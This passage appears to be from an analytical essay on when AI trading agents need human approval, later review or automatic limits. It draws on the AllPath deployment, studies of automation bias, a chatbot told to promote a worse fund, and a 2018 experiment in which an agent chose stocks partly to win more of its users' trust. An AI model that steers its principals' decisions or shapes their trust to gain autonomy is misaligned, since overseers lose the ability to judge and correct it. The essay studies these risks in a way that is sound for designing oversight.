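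One of the proposals the operator approved fixed a mistake in a newly entered Nvidia strategy. The strategy's rules allowed further purchases only while the position's weight in the portfolio was below 12, meaning 12 percent, but the system stored 12 percent as 0.12. Since the weight would never reach 12, the cap had no effect. The agent found the error during a nightly review and proposed caps in the right units.

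### Vetoes based on a view of the market

Both vetoes concerned computer-chip shares. Prices had risen above the levels at which the agent had planned to buy, so it proposed buying closer to the current price. Both proposals passed the checks in code. The operator rejected both, believing that the chip industry moves in cycles and that prices would eventually return to the planned levels.

A limit on order size can't settle a disagreement about where prices are going, so this is the strongest case in the paper for human approval. We don't know whether the vetoes helped, because Zhang doesn't report the account's returns. Zhang also wrote down the reason for the vetoes from memory on 12 September, about two weeks after the second one. Someone who keeps rejecting proposals for the same unstated reason is using approval to make up for an incomplete instruction. The operator could instead have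 added the belief to the strategy's thesis, which the agent reads every night.

### What the agent could not change

In both periods, code prevented a revision from changing a strategy's authorization or status. The agent could tighten a stop-loss, but it couldn't give itself permission to trade without asking or take a strategy out of monitoring. Only the operator could raise the limits on order values and the number of trades. Another check blocked any revision based on an outdated copy of the file, so an old proposal couldn't silently undo a newer decision.

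This freeze is useful because an agent that could widen its own permissions could remove the approval gate. But the freeze doesn't control everything that an existing permission covers. If a strategy is already allowed to trade automatically, a new buying rule can increase the amount of trading that nobody approves, up to the fixed limits.

### Review after eight days

The operator kept supervising the agent after approval ended. The 56 revisions added 19 rules, and the operator later removed 11 of them, a median of eight days after the agent added them. Four of the 11 removals came from one decision on 8 September, when the operator removed an exit rule that the agent had added to four strategies on 31 August. This decision strongly influences the median.

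Zhang interprets the removals as delayed oversight rather than a loss of oversight. That seems fair, but a rule that stays in force for eight days can affect trades throughout that time. Removal also doesn't prove that a rule was wrong, because the operator may have been reorganising the strategy for other reasons. The operator removed 11 of 19 rules made without approval and vetoed two of six proposals when approval was required, but these figures don't show that the agent did worse without approval, because one proposal can contain several changes.

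The system would have gone back to requiring approval if the account had fallen too far below its highest value. This drawdown breaker never tripped, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. The operator risked no real money, and a person with savings at stake might be more vigilant or might interfere too much. The operator also judged the proposals and interpreted the results. The two policies ran one after the other in a changing market, so the deployment can't show which was safer. It is better evidence of the kinds of failure that each check can catch or miss.

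### Screens that looked normal

No check caught AllPath's most worrying failure. All four live strategies stayed in "draft" status for days, and the monitoring code covered only active ones, so their stop-losses were never switched on. Every page displayed the strategies as usual. Only a person could activate a strategy, so the agent could at most have reported the problem. The operator found it by hand and added a "not monitored" label to every page that shows such a strategy.

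Other displays were wrong in less dangerous ways. One showed the time the operator's system submitted an order, 16:27 on a Monday, as the time of the trade, which happened at 09:34 on Tuesday. During the period without approval, the system also recorded orders as submitted although the broker's response contained no order number. This used up five single-use rules on trades that never happened. The operator noticed this while reading the journal.

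Like the −58,000,000 on Citigroup's screen, these displays were more dangerous than an error message because they looked plausible. AllPath's approval screen now recalculates the important figures each time the operator opens it. In its demonstration, a rule to buy AMD shares below $155 triggers at $154.62, but the screen shows the operator that the price has since risen 6.2 percent, to $164.15. Without the second price, someone could approve the purchase believing that the shares still cost less than $155.

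### How readily people defer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The Citigroup trader fit this definition by trusting one field when others on the screen contradicted it. But the trader also dismissed hundreds of correct automated warnings, so telling people to trust software less would not have helped much.

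*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine tested paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks, while the evidence of bias was much weaker among experts doing something close to their real job. An investor with her own money at risk may therefore pay more attention than a typical participant, but she may also lack the expertise that made the professionals harder to mislead.

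Two recent experiments looked at financial decisions. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products. Each participant then saw either an aggressive or a cautious portfolio recommended by AI and could revise their choice. About 81 percent made changes, and most of them moved roughly halfway towards the recommendation. About 37 percent of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios. For example, if the aggressive recommendation had put 80 percent into risky products and the cautious one 40 percent, the two groups' risky holdings would have ended up about 15 percentage points apart. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference, which is a reason to doubt that the rationale on an approval screen has much effect. The recommendations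 came from 2024 models.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) found stronger effects in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. Their participants chose between two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. If an investor puts in x each month, pays β on every purchase and loses a fraction α at the end, her result is (x − β)(1 − α) times a factor that is the same for both funds. One fund is therefore always better for her, whatever the market does, but it isn't obvious which. Suppose fund A charges $1 per purchase and 3 percent at the end, and fund B charges $4 and 1 percent. For someone investing $100 a month, A is better, at 96.03 against 95.04 before the common factor. At $500 a month, B is better, at 491.04 against 484.03.

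The researchers instructed a chatbot to promote one of the funds. Compared with no advice, the chatbot raised the share of participants who chose the better fund by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. The chatbot was just as persuasive when participants learned that it came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice. Human advisers who had no professional training and earned a commission for the same job were less persuasive.

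Participants in both experiments were free to refuse. The Koreans may have held back more because they had already committed to a portfolio of their own, whereas the chatbot's users talked to it before choosing a fund. The tasks differed in too many other ways to be sure. Still, an approval screen could easily require people to enter their own figure first. If Citigroup's system had required the trader to type the basket's expected value in dollars, it could have compared $58 million with $196 billion and stopped.

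People also become worse at refusing when they have to answer too often. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment unrelated to trading, participants approved 40.3 percent of an agent's requests to take actions beyond its task. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with computer files, and 80 involved users who had switched on automatic approval. Some accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. The requests also tended to show a command but not its effect, like asking an investor to approve an order without showing her the cost.

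### An agent that takes its user's trust into account

People can also control an agent by giving it more or less freedom as they see its results. Altshuler and Sarne (2018), in *Modeling Assistant's Autonomy Constraints as a Means for Improving Autonomous Assistant-Agent Design*, built an agent that took this into account when choosing investments. They tested it on 679 people, who each played 20 rounds of a game with 100 virtual dollars. Each round, the player decided how much to entrust to an agent, which put all of it into one of eight stocks and charged 0.2 percent whether or not the investment made money. Players knew the possible returns on each stock but saw only the profit or loss, not which stock the agent had picked.

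Some players had an agent that always chose the stock with the highest expected return. The others had an adaptive agent, which chose the stock with the highest value of

expected return + expected share of funds entrusted next round

It predicted the second term with a model trained on the decisions of 495 earlier players. Suppose stock A scores 0.5 for return but sometimes loses heavily, so the model predicts that the player will entrust only 0.4 of her money afterwards. Stock B scores 0.4 for return but is steadier, and the model predicts that she will entrust 0.7. The first agent picks A for its higher return score, while the adaptive agent adds the two numbers for each stock and picks B, which totals 1.1 against 0.9 for A.

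| Average share of funds entrusted | Highest-return agent | Adaptive agent |
|---|---|---|
| First set of stocks | 54% | 64% |
| Second set, with more variable returns | 41% | 77% |

The adaptive agent started with safer stocks and moved to riskier ones as the game went on. Its users made significantly more profit on average, and the proportion who were satisfied at least doubled. Although the agent passed up the best bet in early rounds, users earned more because they let it invest more of their money.

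Both the players' profits and the agent's commissions rose, but the experiment also shows a weakness in judging an agent by its results. The players thought they were rewarding good performance, while the agent was choosing stocks partly to influence their judgement. An agent designed only to collect commissions could use the same method, and Altshuler and Sarne acknowledge that giving too much weight to autonomy would lead to endless cautious, mediocre choices. Players could hardly have detected this, since they never saw the choices. A reviewer who sees which alternatives the agent rejected is much more likely to detect it.

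More recent work addresses parts of the problem. AllPath's freeze stops an agent from rewriting its own authority, but the agent can still influence the person who sets it. Its drawdown breaker also ties an agent's freedom to recent results, much as the players did. The fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues shows that software can strongly affect a decision that formally belongs to someone else. Neither study tests whether a current trading agent would choose trades to gain more freedom.

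### What to approve, what to review and what to leave to limits

Approving a decision in advance is worthwhile when

p × q × L > c

where p is the chance that the proposal is bad, q is the chance that the person notices, L is the loss that refusing would prevent, and c is the cost of the delay and the person's attention. Suppose p is 5 percent and q is 60 percent. For a change of strategy that could cost an investor 10,000 dollars, approval is worth 300 dollars, easily enough to justify ten minutes of her time. For a child order that could cost her 10 dollars, it is worth 30 cents. With so many child orders to approve, she would probably also stop reading them closely, which lowers q.

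Whether later review is enough depends mainly on how much a trading rule can lose before the review. A rule that loses 20 dollars a day will have lost 160 dollars after eight days, which may be acceptable. A rule that could empty the account in an afternoon needs approval beforehand or a strict limit on its losses.

| Decision | Suitable check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Target portfolio, use of borrowed money | Prior approval | Rare, costly to get wrong, and dependent on the owner's circumstances |
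| More authority or higher limits for the agent | Prior approval | A mistake weakens the other controls |
| An unusually large order that can wait | Prior approval | A person may know why it is wrong |
| Small changes to trading rules | Later review | The owner can reverse the rule before much harm builds up |
| Total fees and number of trades | Later review | The problem appears only over many trades |
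| Size, time and price of child orders | Neither | Too many, and each matters too little |
| Response to a price move lasting under a second | Neither | No person can react in time |

Later review is particularly useful for catching overtrading, because owners of the memecoin agents could have spotted it by adding up a week of fees.

Some companies already divide decisions in a similar way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites, and declines some high-risk tasks. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) switched between setting limits beforehand, watching an agent work, and checking the result. Their choice depended on trust and time pressure as well as risk,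 so people in a hurry may check less when an error is more likely.

Decisions in the "neither" rows need automatic limits, and people still have to set and review those limits. Citigroup had a control that suspended orders in a stock after its price had moved too far. In March 2020, the desk responsible raised the threshold from 5 to 15 percent because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it again until after the error of May 2022. The FCA concluded that the firm would have sold less that morning if the threshold had still been 5 percent.
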